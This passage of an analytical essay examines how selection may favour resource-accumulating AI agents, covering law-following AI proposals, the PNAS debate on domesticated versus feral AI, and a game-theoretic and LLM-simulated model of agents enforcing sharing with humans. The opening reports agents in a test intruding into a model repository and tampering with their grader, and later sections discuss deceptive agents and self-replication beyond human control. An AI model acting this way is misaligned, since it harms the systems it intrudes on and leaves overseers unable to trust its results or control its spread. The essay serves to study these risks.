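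An incident outside these simulations is harder to interpret. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, the model repository. According to *Alignment by Socialization*, the test rewarded only capturing a piece of target data, and the intended route was closed for 30 to 40% of the targets. Investigators found that much of the activity aimed to fool or tamper with the grading system, but also that some agents refused or held back. Brennan, Lo and Zhao caution that none of this shows how the agents acquired their behaviour.

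Results from business tests are more mixed on whether misconduct is profitable, since the model that made the most money in Andon Labs' vending machine test never lied. Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than Hendrycks's: selection gradually reduces compliance where buyers reward claims they can't check.

### Relying on law

If selection can weaken compliance, one response is to protect it by law, in the hope that law-abiding agents will be safe whatever else they want. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with few skills to sell cares much more about low prices and whether the inhabitants respect property than about how they would answer a survey on values. Humans will be in the retiree's position once robots are far more capable than people. Hanson thinks that if robots keep peace among themselves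 and with humans under the same law, people's "retirement income" will buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

This makes accumulation by robots fairly harmless, since people keep what they own and trade for the rest. But in Ely and Szentes's model, property stops yielding anything to live on even though the law protects every owner. Hanson's retirees need their property to keep its value, which respect for property law does not guarantee. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that people would in principle gain far more from an AI that wanted them to do well than from one that merely traded with them.

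*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the preference for law a design requirement. AI agents would serve their principals, the people they act for, only within the law, and would refuse illegal orders. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". The requirement would apply first in high-stakes settings such as government, where immunity often protects officials who break the law. The law would place duties on the agents themselves without granting them the rights of legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this status with that of Spanish entities without legal personality.

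O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect agents to follow the law by default. Developers can't yet reliably make an agent do what its principal intends, so even an honest principal may get an agent that breaks the law. An agent that did exactly what it was told would commit crimes for a dishonest principal. The researchers prefer law to a developer's own ethical code because they consider law a more legitimate source of limits. In 2024, when Google's image generator depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, many people objected to a company building its values into a product they used.

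Some of their proposals would change what selection rewards. Courts could let people cancel contracts a henchman induced them to sign, which would take away the profit as well as punish the act. Government agents could refuse to deal with agents that can't prove they follow the law, and AI chips could be built not to run such agents. Both measures would reduce the henchman's ordinary earnings even if no violation were caught, so in the earlier example it would no longer start from 5%.

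O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that the state can spend less on enforcement if agents reliably follow the law. But this could undermine the scheme, because violators gain most when enforcement is lax. If detection in the earlier example fell to 1%, a rare violator would grow by about 7.2% a period, while lawful agents grew by 5%. Built-in compliance would prevent this only if nobody could remove it, or if inspectors kept looking even when they found almost no violations.

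The proposal is still at an early stage and does not cover every law. O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* refers to a defined set of rules, and the 2025 article does not settle which laws belong in that set or how strictly private companies' agents should have to follow them. More than forty scholars discussed such questions in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

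### Lawful influence over the rules

An agent can obey every law and still work to change the law by drafting comments on proposed regulations or funding lawsuits likely to set a useful precedent. It can also look for profitable acts that no statute mentions. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that many immoral acts are legal, often rightly so. Hanson acknowledged a similar problem in his own analogy, in which a country that admits many newcomers might worry that they would vote to overturn the law under which it prospers. One of his readers replied that such laws would have to effectively prevent power from being centralised.

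This kind of influence is more worthwhile for agents with larger holdings. Suppose a change in the rules would cost $1 million in lawyers and lobbyists and add half a percentage point to an agent's annual growth. For an agent with $10 million, the change brings in $50,000 a year and takes 20 years to pay for itself. For one with $1 billion, it brings in $5 million a year and pays for itself in under three months. Lawful accumulation can therefore weaken the limits on accumulation without anyone breaking a rule.

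Among agents that lobby, selection favours those that seek narrow benefits, such as an exemption that only they qualify for or a licence that newcomers can't afford. A tax cut for all AI-run businesses helps an agent's rivals as much as the agent that lobbied for it, and the rivals didn't pay for the campaign. The exception is an agent that already holds most of a market, because it receives most of the benefit of any general change.

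Each available remedy covers only part of the problem. Legislators can, for example, write broad standards, such as a ban on "unfair" practices, instead of precise rules. According to *Law*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, precise rules may cover too little or too much, while standards need interpretation. A standard gives an agent fewer gaps to exploit but more room to dispute its meaning, and a rich agent can afford a longer dispute.

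O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent decide what the law requires by predicting how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore the agent's own power to bribe a judge, hide evidence or persuade the president to pardon it, so that the agent wouldn't treat an act as legal merely because it could arrange to get away with it. But this restriction wouldn't stop an agent from campaigning openly for a new statute and then obeying it. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that if every law-following agent defers to the courts, a single judge's ruling could redirect all of them at once, which would increase the pressure on judges.

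Legislators could go further and forbid agents to lobby or to start lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI agents will need new laws of their own, and this ban could be one of them. It would be hard to apply, because agents act for owners who have the right to petition their government. An agent that recommends a campaign and pays human lobbyists might comply with the ban and have the same effect as one that lobbies directly. Limits on owners' spending would cover that case too, but they would also restrict people who have no agents.

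O'Keefe and colleagues aim for a minimal policy that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves courts and legislatures to correct the rest later. This is reasonable while agents hold few resources, but less so if the agents' owners gain enough influence to block the corrections. Limits on political spending and on agents' access to officials would therefore have to come before the agents' holdings grow large.

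## Human control over which agents are copied

The investor with ten shops can change what her agents are like without a new law. When she opens an eleventh shop, she decides which agent to copy, and she can rewrite its instructions first. The most developed reply to the evolutionary argument, Boudry and Friederich's 2025 article *The Selfish Machine?* in *Philosophical Studies*, starts from this power. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think we can infer little from those conditions about which traits will spread, because that depends on who does the selecting and what they want.

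Boudry and Friederich mainly criticize Hendrycks, who they think uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument that AI systems will evolve uses a minimal definition, which covers a farmer choosing a bull as well as a drought killing weak cattle. But his argument that the systems will be selfish relies on what happened to wild animals, whose breeding nobody controlled. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the distinction between controlled and uncontrolled breeding because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that a population evolves either way, but they think the distinction determines whether selfish traits win.

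### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions work as a pass-or-fail test. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith instead compared populations by degree, placing them in a *Darwinian space* whose dimensions measure how closely their evolution resembles the standard cases in biology. These dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in an individual make only small changes to its success, and how much success depends on the individual's own features rather than luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but never mutate.

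Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to lie toward the margin too, for several reasons:

- **Source of variation:** cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion DNA letters copied. In AI, designers may introduce most of the changes on purpose.
- **Lines of descent:** animals inherit from their parents, while AI developers borrow freely from competitors, so family lines become tangled.
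- **Size of steps:** engineers can replace a whole design at once, instead of altering it a little in each generation.
- **Direction:** people partly foresee what a change will do, and they choose which versions to keep.

They consider human foresight the most important of these, and only it offers much protection against rule-abiding accumulators. Deliberate edits can raise a retention rate as easily as lower it. Borrowing between firms would spread a profitable instruction faster than descent alone, since a shop owner could copy it from a rival she has never met. Large steps allow an agent that saves 60% to replace one that saves 20%, with no versions in between. Whether foresight slows any of this depends on what people look for when they choose agents.

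### Dogs, cats and control of reproduction

Biologists usually count a species as domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. When animals regain control over their breeding, they go feral. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. By that test, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were domesticated, because people at OpenAI decided what to build and what to release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

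Domestication can reverse the usual results of selection. Breeders of many kinds of dog wanted meek, obedient animals, so they killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. Lewontin's conditions still held, but selection made the dogs less aggressive. Other breeders selected for aggression and produced fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that keeps only the AI systems that kill most effectively is also domesticating them.

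The dog breeders could act against aggression because they noticed it and suffered from it. The investor has no such warning when a shop agent puts more of its earnings into stock, and she may be pleased that the shop is growing. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, where a breeder has a result in mind, from unconscious selection, where people keep the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. The investor selects methodically for growth and unconsciously for agents that keep their earnings in the shop. The resulting change in her population of agents is therefore domesticated evolution, and Boudry and Friederich's account gives no reason to think it would stop.

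Their conclusion is compatible with the argument about accumulators. They call an AI agent selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. An agent that retains 60% because its prompt tells it to is not selfish in this sense. A market could fill up with such agents even if none of them had survival as a goal.

Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that a clever agent might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to be the cause, agents would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. A retention rate, however, could keep rising without being hidden, as long as nobody objected to it.

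### Planes and reactors

Hendrycks argues that competition pushes companies toward riskier AI. Boudry and Friederich answer with two technologies that became safer while companies competed to sell them. One is air travel. Passengers wanted safe flights, so airlines publicised their safety records and investigated every accident. Regulation, both national and international, and better engineering also made flying safer. Safety lapses could ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

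Safety standards for nuclear power rose for decades, although early critics predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would erode them. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources by expected deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste. Some analysts think the rules have become too strict and have held the industry back.

These cases refute the claim that competition always makes a technology more dangerous. But a plane crash happens on a known date, kills people and can usually be traced to an airline, so passengers can switch airlines and courts can award damages. There is no comparable event when agents across a market move from retaining 40% of their earnings to retaining 50%. Each shop's customers still get their candles, and no court would find that anyone had suffered a loss. Nuclear power is the more useful comparison, since it was mainly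 governments that insisted on standards stricter than the cheapest reactor would have met.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from both technologies in two ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, whereas in a reactor they can identify failures such as a loss of coolant. It is also opaque, even to its makers. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and that this ignorance never made selection blind, although a crop occasionally turned poisonous.

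Neither difference is a serious obstacle, at least for retention. A retention rate is one number that an owner can calculate from a bank statement without understanding the model. The other kinds of accumulation are harder to measure. A firm may not know how many databases its agents can now read, or how many decisions its staff approve without checking.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues warned about evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They describe a breeder scenario, which corresponds to domestication, and an ecosystem scenario, which corresponds to going feral. They argue that in an ecosystem, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. One example is Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

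They also think breeding is a weaker safeguard with AI than it was with livestock. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect a farmer's ability to decide which cows breed. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry is a professor, this may erode human control over which systems are copied.

Accumulating resources can weaken an owner's control over an agent even if the agent never resists. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that greater ability brings no wish to escape, since chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are as easy to switch off as ever. This is a fair point about motives, but a chess program gains no resources by winning. A shop agent that wins may get a larger budget and more shops, and its owner then loses more by switching it off. If copies of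 one agent run nine of the investor's ten shops and she finds a fault in their shared prompt, she has to tolerate the fault or close most of her business until she fixes it.

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and many people then decide which versions do well. Boudry calls this a "multi-breeder" situation and points out that it was normal in the history of farming. Thousands of people, often unconsciously, made the decisions that produced medieval crops and dog breeds. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish.

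He makes the same distinction in response to Müller and colleagues' warning that companies may select AI for keeping users engaged or for reaching the market quickly. He agrees that such AI could do harm, as cigarettes did when tobacco companies designed them to be addictive, but he attributes the harm to human intentions such as making a profit, not to blind evolution. He thus grants that selection by people seeking profit can spread something harmful on a large scale, which is all the argument about accumulators requires, even if his distinction settles what to call the process.

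The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that humans chose the tests and so still decide which agents reproduce. He is right about this system, but the same would be true if humans chose to copy agents based on their bank balances, so the fact that humans chose a test is not enough to predict which traits it will spread.

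Boudry published a version of this essay in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS later printed a condensed version as a letter titled "Domesticated, not feral". Müller and colleagues responded in a reply dated 2 July 2026. Their most specific objection to breeding is that people can judge a complex AI system only by its "phenotype", meaning its outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but would do something disastrous about 100 times over a million tasks.

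Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that developers will probably have to judge AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that this carries some risk. He says dog breeders had to do the same until modern genetics. But one dog that bites can injure only the few people it meets, while a fault in a widely copied model is present in every copy.

Rare failures matter less for accumulation, because an agent accumulates resources every day in full view of its owner. Outward behaviour is still a poor guide, because an owner who has watched an agent manage $20,000 has no evidence of how it would manage $20 million. No test at the smaller scale gives the agent the same choices, and by the time the owner can observe it at the larger scale, it already directs the money.

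Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. They want regulation now because some experts fear the collapse of society. Boudry objects that the principle does not account for what people lose when a technology is held back, and he blames it for deaths from air pollution where fossil fuels were burned instead of using nuclear power. Both Boudry and Müller and colleagues think governments should ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

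That ban would barely affect rule-abiding accumulators, because an agent that follows instructions doesn't copy itself without permission. Cases where somebody has given permission in general terms are harder. Suppose the investor tells her best agent to open a new shop wherever it expects a return of 10%. She has set the criterion and can withdraw it, but she no longer chooses each copy.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is a first attempt to adapt the mathematics of biological evolution to AI systems that design their successors. The traits of future systems would depend partly on how well earlier ones designed and spread their descendants. Lo and Zhao expect such evolution to become harder to monitor and control as systems get better at improving themselves, especially if people evaluate them badly. Boudry and Friederich point out that it still wouldn't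 be blind, because the AI would plan it. That is little reassurance in the investor's case, because the agent would be planning for the 10% return she asked for.

### What selection acts on in machine learning

Boudry draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who reached similar conclusions independently. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that what exists depends on what selection keeps. Evolution kept whole organisms that survived and reproduced, so self-preservation underlies everything else animals do. Machine learning developers keep the parameters that lower a model's error in training, the designs that learn efficiently and the training methods that produce useful systems. None of these choices rewards a system for persisting. Many AI products also have no lasting self to preserve, because they assemble several models for a task and dissolve the group afterwards.

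This is a good reason to doubt that training by itself gives agents a drive to survive or to hoard. But selection continues after training. When a marketing manager picks one of four advertising agents, she compares the results of whole packages, each made up of a model, a prompt, a budget and a set of permissions. A package can keep growing while its parts change, as a pension fund can after its managers leave.

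Deception can help an agent that runs a business to spread. If the agent gets a lower price by lying to a supplier, and its owner copies whichever agent made the most money, the lie helped it spread. Honest thrift can help in the same way. Boudry, drawing on Drexler, therefore goes too far when he writes that nothing about a deployed model's future spread depends on whether it succeeds in deceiving anyone. Drexler is more careful. In a footnote, he lists the ways in which systems could still come to pursue goals of their own, and he writes "beware" about one of them, economic pressure on "AI/corporate entities".

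Drexler worries most that AI will become too good at pleasing people. Social media algorithms increased engagement, as companies had selected them to do, and caused addiction and polarisation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise expects submissive systems that flatter their users, and finds nothing in the selection or training of AI that would create a desire to dominate. Flattery has already done serious harm, since some people became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after a chatbot encouraged them.

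Selecting agents that please people can easily favor agents that accumulate resources. An agent whose only goal is to satisfy an owner who wants growth will accumulate as much as it lawfully can. Users are also more likely to give an agent access to their email and bank accounts if they enjoy working with it, and less likely to read its proposals before approving them.

### Who would select against lawful gain

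At the end of their article, Boudry and Friederich say they expect profit incentives, consumer satisfaction, regulations and safety protocols to guide the selection of AI. They doubt that selfish and dominance-hungry systems would have an advantage as long as these criteria are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection. Profit supports this argument least, because although it may well be unrelated to aggression, it is closely related to accumulation. An owner who copies the agents that build up the most capital is selecting for accumulation for her own benefit, and she has every right to do so.

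Other people who influence an agent's success have little reason to prefer one that holds fewer resources. Customers care about price and quality, and a shop that reinvests may offer better prices than one that pays out all its profits. Lenders and suppliers prefer businesses with reserves. Developers generally earn more when their agents do more. Competitors would like a rival to shrink, but they have no say in whether its owner copies it.

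Some owners select agents that pay out their earnings. A pensioner who lives on the income from her shops does this, and a founder who wants to retire might too. A cautious firm may also limit how much any single agent controls, as a bank limits each of its traders. But the firm can meet that limit by dividing $1 million among ten copies of the same agent, which leaves the population's average retention rate unchanged.

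Boudry's point about breeders with different tastes helps show how much owners with different preferences could affect the agents' average retention. Suppose every owner in a market starts with equal numbers of agents that retain 20% and 60%, and expands the kind she prefers by a fifth each year. If all the owners prefer the 60% agents, average retention rises from 40% to 41.8% in the first year. If a fifth of the owners prefer the 20% agents instead, it rises to 41.1%. It stays at 40% only if the owners split evenly. Dog breeds diverged because breeders wanted different things from their dogs, but most shop owners want their business to grow, even though they sell different things.

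That leaves governments as the only selectors with a lasting reason to care about the total. They collect taxes and enforce competition law, and a very rich owner might try to influence them. But governments rarely choose which agents a firm copies, and most of their rules forbid particular acts.

### The size of the correction

The Price equation gives the size of the correction needed to keep average retention constant. In the investor's shops, copying a saver raises the average from 40% to about 41.8% in the first round, so a correction must lower it by about 1.8 percentage points. How much any one agent must change depends on where the investor applies the correction.

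| Agents whose instructions she changes | Cut needed in the first round |
|---|---|
| All eleven | 1.8 points each |
| The six savers | 3.3 points each, from 60% to 56.7% |
| Only the new one | 20 points, from 60% to 40% |

She would have to repeat the correction for as long as she kept favouring the savers. If their number keeps growing by a fifth each round and she trims every agent equally, she must cut another 1.8 points in the second round. After ten rounds, the cuts add up to 14.4 points, and the original savers retain 45.6%. The yearly cut has by then fallen to about 0.8 points, because savers already run 86% of the shops and there are fewer other agents left to displace. If the savers instead doubled in a single round while the number of other agents stayed the same, she would have to cut 6.7 points at the start. Software is easy to copy, so that rate is plausible.

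Alternatively, she could remove the savers' copying advantage. She could open one new shop with each kind of agent, which leaves the average at 40%. She could also rank her agents by their earnings per dollar before reinvestment. A saver and a spender with equally good judgement would then score the same, so retention would not affect which one she copied. She would not have to make repeated cuts under this rule, and it is probably how she should compare her agents anyway.

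Neither method stops money from compounding inside the shops. If all ten start with the same capital and earn 10% a year, the savers' shops grow by 6% and the others by 2%. Average retention, weighted by capital, rises by about 0.4 percentage points in the first year, even if she copies nothing. To stop that too, she would have to move money between shops or take more of it out.

### What makes the correction hard

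A single investor can do all this in an afternoon, but a market has many investors. If half of them leave their agents alone, the other half must lower retention by 3.6 points in the first round to hold the overall average at 40%. The agents of investors who make this correction also account for a shrinking share of the market. At a return of 10%, an owner whose agents retain 40% grows by 4% a year, while one whose agents retain 60% grows by 6% and, starting with the same capital, has twice as much after about 36 years. The first owner has more to spend in the meantime and may be content with that.

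Müller and colleagues would solve the problem of scattered deployers by putting AI reproduction under central human control. They say this control must be absolute and complete because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this argument for AI that has already gone feral, but it also applies to law-abiding shops. If the investor caps retained cash at 40% and keeps copying the agents whose shops grow fastest, she will tend to select agents that stay under the cap by prepaying for next year's advertising or filling a warehouse in December. These agents obey her instruction while their shops keep accumulating resources in a form she doesn't measure.

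Absolute control would have to cover every such form and every private copy of a published model. It would also give one office the authority to decide which agents may exist. Decision authority is one of the things an agent or its owner can accumulate, and this office would hold more of it than any shop agent is likely to gain. Limiting a few large owners would be less complete but easier to defend.

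Opaque models also make correction harder. The investor can edit a percentage in a prompt and see on the next statement whether the edit worked. If the tendency to save is in a model's weights, she has no such number to change, and further training might alter other behaviour as well. In Ely and Szentes's model economy, even a small departure can spread when buyers can't read the software.

The drift may also be too small for any one owner to notice. Suppose that each shop's actual retention varies by about five points from year to year for ordinary reasons, such as a broken freezer or a slow December. The average of ten shops would then typically move by about two points a year even without selection, so an owner of ten shops couldn't distinguish a rise of 1.8 points from chance. If a hundred such owners combined their figures, chance would typically move the average of all 1,000 shops by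 only about 0.2 points, and the same rise would be clear.

Someone would therefore have to combine the figures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, propose records that would help. They want regulators to ask whether an AI system can become a lineage, and they list market performance as one of the selection pressures to look for. Developers of high-impact agents would have to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and models, and keep to fixed limits, such as not letting an agent buy its own cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised.

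The investor's shops would comply with all these limits, since she approves each copy and can revoke it. In her case, the ancestry records would be more useful than the limits because they would show how many successors each agent had, which is its fitness. If owners also reported the share of earnings each agent retained, a regulator could calculate the covariance between that share and the number of successors to see whether accumulators were spreading, without understanding the models.

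## Whether agents can enforce sharing on one another

Records of an agent's ancestry are useful only if somebody can act on them. Chassang considers a more distant future in which nobody can. In this future, AI agents run all production and decide how much of it goes to people. People wrote the agents' original instructions but can no longer change them. Chassang asks whether the agents could still make one another share with people.

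Agents would enforce sharing through trade. An *enforcer* is an agent that shares with humans and refuses to trade with agents that do not. If agents need each other's goods, a selfish agent that is refused trade loses some of the output it would have used to grow. This loss works like a fine imposed by trading partners instead of a court.

### The farming game

Chassang's model economy produces beer. Half the agents run barley farms and half run hops farms, and each round has three stages.

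1. Each agent plants a crop.
2. The game pairs every barley farm at random with a hops farm. Each agent sees the rules its partner follows and decides whether to trade. If both agree, each gets beer. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each agent gives a share of its beer, s, to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

Some farms then die, and each agent's chance of winning a vacant site is proportional to what it invested. Each new farm starts with the rules of the farm that won the site.

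An agent's retention rate in this game is 1 − s, and the game assumes a link between retention and fitness that real markets might lack. Selfish agents follow the rules and don't steal or cheat, but the rules don't require them to share. People own nothing and live on what the agents give them, whereas in Ely and Szentes's model people owned everything and still had nothing to live on.

### Why unconditional sharers disappear

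The *replicator equation* describes how the mix of agents changes in a very large population. If μ is the fraction of farms that follow a particular set of rules, then

rate of change of μ = μ × (f − mean f) / mean f

Here f is the fitness of those farms, which is the fraction of beer they invest times the chance that their trade goes through. Farms with above-average fitness become more common. The right-hand side is the selection term of the Price equation, with "follows these rules" as the trait.

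Suppose 99% of agents are altruists, which give away half their beer and trade with anyone, and 1% are selfish. Every trade goes through, so altruists have a fitness of 0.5 and selfish agents a fitness of 1. If every farm died each round, the ratio of selfish to altruist farms would double each round, and selfish farms would be in the majority after seven rounds.

Generosity can survive in nature when groups of generous individuals do better than groups of selfish ones. Chassang points out that this doesn't help agents that give beer to humans, because that beer does nothing for other agents. A valley full of altruists would win vacant sites at half the rate of a valley full of selfish agents, even if the two valleys never traded.

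### Rules about other agents' rules

Enforcers do better than altruists at first. A selfish agent that appears among enforcers dies out because they refuse to trade with it. But an agent that shares and trades with everyone does as well as an enforcer, as long as all its neighbours share. Nothing removes these lenient agents, and if they become common, selfish agents can find trading partners again.

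The enforcers could add a second rule, to refuse lenient agents as well. Nobody would then check whether agents follow the second rule, so the enforcers could add a third. Chassang's first proposition is that no finite chain of this kind is stable. No agent refuses to trade with those who break the highest rule that anyone in the population follows. An agent that drops that rule therefore loses no partners and may gain some, and selection never removes such agents. The same argument then applies to the next rule down, and finally to sharing itself. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. It could be slow, because an agent that drops the top rule gains nothing at first.

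A rule that refers to itself closes the gap. A *norm enforcer* shares, and refuses any agent whose rules are weaker than its own in any respect, including this one. Let ε be the fraction of farms with weaker rules. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, so their fitness is (1 − s)(1 − ε). The others can trade only among themselves, so theirs is at most ε. Norm enforcers therefore grow as long as

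ε < (1 − s) / (2 − s)

If norm enforcers give away half their beer, they are fitter than selfish farms only when less than one third of farms are selfish. When 30% of farms are selfish, the enforcers have a fitness of 0.35 and the selfish farms 0.30. At 40%, the figures are 0.30 and 0.40. The second proposition is that the enforcers' rule resists any rare invader.

It still fails in the long run if the population is finite and mutations keep arriving. Selfish agents need only a third of the farms to tip the balance, while norm enforcers need two thirds to tip it back. To measure the effect, Chassang considers N farms, of which one dies at a time, with very rare mutations that are equally likely in both directions. The population then spends almost all its time entirely selfish or entirely made up of norm enforcers, and the split depends on how often a single mutant takes over:

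- a selfish mutant among norm enforcers: 1 / (2 − s)^(N−1)
- a norm enforcer among selfish agents: ((1 − s) / (2 − s))^(N−1)

Dividing the second expression by the first gives (1 − s)^(N−1), and the norm enforcers' long-run share can't exceed this ratio. With s = 0.5 and ten farms, a selfish mutant takes over about once in 38 attempts and a norm enforcer once in 19,683, so norm enforcers make up the population about 0.2% of the time. If they gave away only a tenth of their beer, that figure would be 28% with ten farms, but only 0.003% with 100.

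This third proposition is less alarming than it looks, because the collapse also takes longer in a larger population. With 100 farms and s = 0.5, a lone selfish mutant succeeds about once in 270 quadrillion attempts. If mutations were rare and independent, the norm would almost certainly not fail within a human lifetime. The risk is greater if mutations are frequent or if one change affects many agents at once. For example, if a third of the farms ran on the same model, one faulty update could immediately push the population past the tipping point.

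### What happened when language models played

Chassang also ran the game with 100 farms for 100 rounds, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to make every decision. Each farm followed a *constitution*, a list of up to ten plain-English principles that its trading partner could read. All the farms in a run began with the same constitution.

- **Altruist:** return at least 50% of the beer to humans, and avoid rotten seeds.
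- **Enforcer:** also refuse partners that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcer:** also refuse partners that aren't selective about their own partners, or don't require selectiveness in turn.

Forty farms died each round. Each farm also had a one in four chance that the model would rewrite a random principle in its constitution from scratch, using only the farm's experience in that round. The model then revised the whole constitution. The constitution was the farm's only memory, so notes about which seeds grew best and promises to humans had to share its limited space.

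The table gives averages over ten runs for each constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer to humans | Beer to humans (units) | Beer produced (units) | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

Enforcers gave people 44% more beer than altruists did. The stricter norm gave people a larger share, but of a smaller total because so many trades fell through. The 60 extra units could easily be due to chance. People's share had fallen to about 6% in all three cases by the last twenty rounds.

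Few constitutions became wholly selfish. Promises to humans became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by advice about seeds and growth. Agents kept refusing trades after most of the sharing had stopped, so people bore the burden of enforcement and got little in return.

Loose rules may explain part of this decline. An agent that lowered its commitment from 50% to 40% still satisfied every enforcer and could invest a fifth more than its neighbours. Rewriting would also have removed promises even without selection. If a rewrite is equally likely to hit any of the ten slots, a given principle has a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round, so half of all lineages would lose their original promise within 28 rounds. Selection can work faster. With 40 deaths a round, and ignoring chance, a selfish type that started with one farm among 99 altruists would gain a majority in about 15 rounds.

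To separate the two causes, Chassang would need runs in which vacant sites went to random farms, like the neutral condition in Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment. The comparison between constitutions is more reliable because all of them went through the same rewriting process.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Norm enforcers do worst when they are rare, since they give beer away and have hardly anyone to trade with. Chassang's remedy is the *pragmatic enforcer*, whose behaviour depends on how common its own kind is. One version, which gives away up to half its beer, follows this schedule:

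| Pragmatic enforcers' share of farms | Trades with | Gives to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Everyone | Nothing |
| 50% to 85% | Its own kind | Nothing |
| 85% to 95% | Its own kind | Rising from nothing to half |
| Above 95% | Its own kind | Half |

When pragmatic enforcers make up less than 50% of farms, they behave the same way as selfish agents, so selection doesn't work against them. Above 50%, their refusals lower selfish agents' fitness more than their own, and they build up a lead before enforcement starts to harm them. At 70% of farms, their fitness is 0.7, against 0.3 for selfish agents. Chassang's fourth proposition is that, with suitable thresholds and very rare mutations, the population spends at least half its time made up entirely of pragmatic enforcers. This is a cautious lower bound, since the same formulas give about 99% for ten farms and the schedule above, compared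 with 0.2% for norm enforcers.

The constitution Chassang tested, for "pragmatic enforcers", was more generous than this. It told agents to give 50% when their partner had committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. If the average share going to humans fell below 40%, the agents relaxed their trading rules and required only that a partner give something. People received 33.0% of the beer over the whole run, or 4,334 units, a quarter more than from norm enforcers. The evidence for that difference is borderline (p-value about 5%), but pragmatic enforcers also gave people the largest share in ten runs with the small open model Qwen3-8B and in two single runs with GPT-5 mini. Their sharing declined too, but they shared more than agents under the other constitutions throughout.

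Under the theoretical schedule, people get nothing when pragmatic enforcers run 84% of the farms. A fall from 95% to 85% cuts people's share from half the beer to none, so anyone who depended on it would need enough stored to last until the majority recovered, which might take a very long time. Chassang's defence is that a principle may last longer if its followers relax it under pressure than if they all die out. This seems right as far as it goes, since norm enforcers in a minority soon give people nothing either.

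But the promise to resume sharing also has to survive while it isn't being used. While these agents are in the minority, one that has lost the promise grows exactly as fast as one that still has it, so selection doesn't prevent mutations from erasing it. Chassang's analytical models don't include agents that have lost the promise. Outside observers would also be unable to distinguish a patient enforcer from a selfish agent that promises to share later, because the two behave identically. The tested constitution avoids this problem by requiring agents to always give at least 30%. The fourth proposition therefore doesn't cover it, since an agent that gives away 30% expands at only 70% of a selfish agent's speed when both can trade freely.

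### When refusing to trade works

A modest sharing norm is much easier to defend than a generous one. If the norm is to give away a fraction s, and enforcers complete all their trades, a selfish agent outgrows them when it completes more than a fraction 1 − s of its own. It must complete more than half its trades when the norm is to give away half, and more than nine in ten when the norm is to give away a tenth.

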